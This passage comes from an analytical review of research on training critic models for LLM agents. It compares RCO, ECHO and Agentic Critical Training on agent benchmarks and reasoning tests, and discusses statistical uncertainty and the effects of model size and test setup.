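*No More Stale Feedback* appears to test directly whether revision rewards carry over to multi-turn tasks. It runs RCO in four agent environments, although Yu and colleagues developed the method to improve critiques of single answers, such as chat replies. All the models in the table started from the same version of Qwen3-4B.

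| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.12 | 0.32 | 4.50 | 20.25 | 7.80 |
| RCO | 35.64 | 3.00 | 16.50 | 25.75 | 20.22 |
| GRPO | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.57 |

RCO's average is 50 points lower than GRPO's, but GRPO trains the policy and RCO trains only the critic. The untrained policy used with RCO can complete hardly any tasks in ALFWorld. As the paper notes, RCO does badly mainly because its policy never learns. The gap is therefore not evidence that RCO trains poor critics for agents.

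RCO compares better with the untrained model, beating its average by 12.4 points, though more than half of that gain comes from WebShop. It isn't clear how much RCO's training contributed, because the untrained policy might have improved with an untrained critic, or just with another attempt. A fair test would compare the same policy's results with an RCO-trained critic, an ECHO-trained critic, an untrained critic, and a retry without any critique.

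ECHO is better evidence that revision rewards work for agents, but it also trains the policy, so it differs from CTRL in method as well as data.

### Answering questions after training to judge actions

*Agentic Critical Training* provides the main evidence for transfer from multi-turn to single-turn tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B models only on ALFWorld's household tasks, then tested them on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

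| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to reason first | 86.93 ± 0.74 | 51.52 ± 1.89 |
| Imitation | 87.00 ± 0.33 | 44.61 ± 0.95 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87.07 ± 0.77 | 52.36 ± 1.32 |
| Judging stage only | 87.73 ± 0.19 | 53.37 ± 0.63 |

The judging stage gives the highest average on both tests, but it beats the untrained model by only 0.80 points on MATH-500 and 1.85 on GPQA-Diamond, or about four questions on each. The GPQA-Diamond lead is smaller than the standard deviation of the untrained model's runs. The leads are 1.8 and 1.6 times their standard errors, respectively, which is suggestive but not convincing with three runs each.

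The true uncertainty is larger because all three runs used the same trained model, as in the agent tests. Other methods also came close. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning reached 52.4% on GPQA-Diamond, and Agent-R, which imitates attempts that include a mistake and its correction, reached 52.9%. Just telling the untrained model to reason first raised its GPQA-Diamond score by 8.6 points.

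A physics question may help explain the trained judge's gain. Asked for the energies of two particles produced by a decaying pion, the judge worked out an answer and then checked the listed options against the conservation of energy. The untrained model didn't check the options systematically. Choosing among listed answers resembles choosing between two actions, so practice at judging actions may help most on multiple-choice questions. But this is one example that the researchers picked, and it doesn't show how often the trained model checks its answers or whether checking raised its score.

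The evidence is stronger that judging actions does less harm than imitating them. Imitation training lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 6.9 points, far more than the variation between runs. The researchers attribute the drop to short training records that contain actions but little reasoning. Reinforcement learning afterwards brought the score back to about its original level.

The model with the best reasoning scores had completed only the judging stage and was a weaker agent than the fully trained model, solving 62% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms compared with 96%. The reasoning results don't include the fully trained model, which might have lost the small reasoning gain during imitation.

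### Small models and easy environments

Most of the models trained in these experiments have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and some of their gains may come from learning what larger models have already learned. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash completed 97.0% of ALFWorld tasks with only a prompt, while their 8B model reached 90.5% after ICRL training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the previous generation, completed 78.5%, so the improvement between the two Gemini models was about as large as the gains from many agent-training methods.

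ALFWorld is thus a weak test of whether critic training would help a stronger model. If a policy already completes 97% of the tasks, even a perfect critic can raise its success rate by only three points. Success also depends on a small set of household routines, such as searching likely places and walking to an object before using it. A method that helps a small model learn these routines may not help a large model, which may already be able to carry them out.

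On WebShop, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 53.0% of tasks, while the 8B model reached 76.0% with ICRL. A large general model can therefore still have a lot to learn from training in a particular environment. But some of what it would learn may be specific to WebShop, such as which options count towards the score, and would be of little use on another shopping site.

Untrained models' scores also depend heavily on the test setup. Qwen3-4B completed 22% of ALFWorld tasks in Lin and colleagues' tests and 51% in ACT's, where the prompt included an instruction to reason first. In ECHO's tests, a later version of Qwen3-4B completed only 0.3%, and even GPT-5 completed 35.1%, although small models scored above 90% after training. The untrained models' low scores probably reflect unfamiliar commands and formats as much as poor decisions. When training raises a score from nearly zero to 90%,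 some of the gain comes from the model learning how to take part in the test, which it could learn by practicing with almost any useful reward.

Model size made little difference on Plan-RewardBench. The 4B, 30B and 235B versions of Qwen3-Instruct scored 67.4%, 66.8% and 69.5%, and GPT-5 scored 68.5%. Comparing long trajectories may be hard for all of them, or the labels may contain errors or reflect preferences that differ from the judges'. Newer models may do better, since OSWorld-Pro's best judge came close to human accuracy on subgoals. These results don't show whether training a critic on single answers would improve such a judge further.
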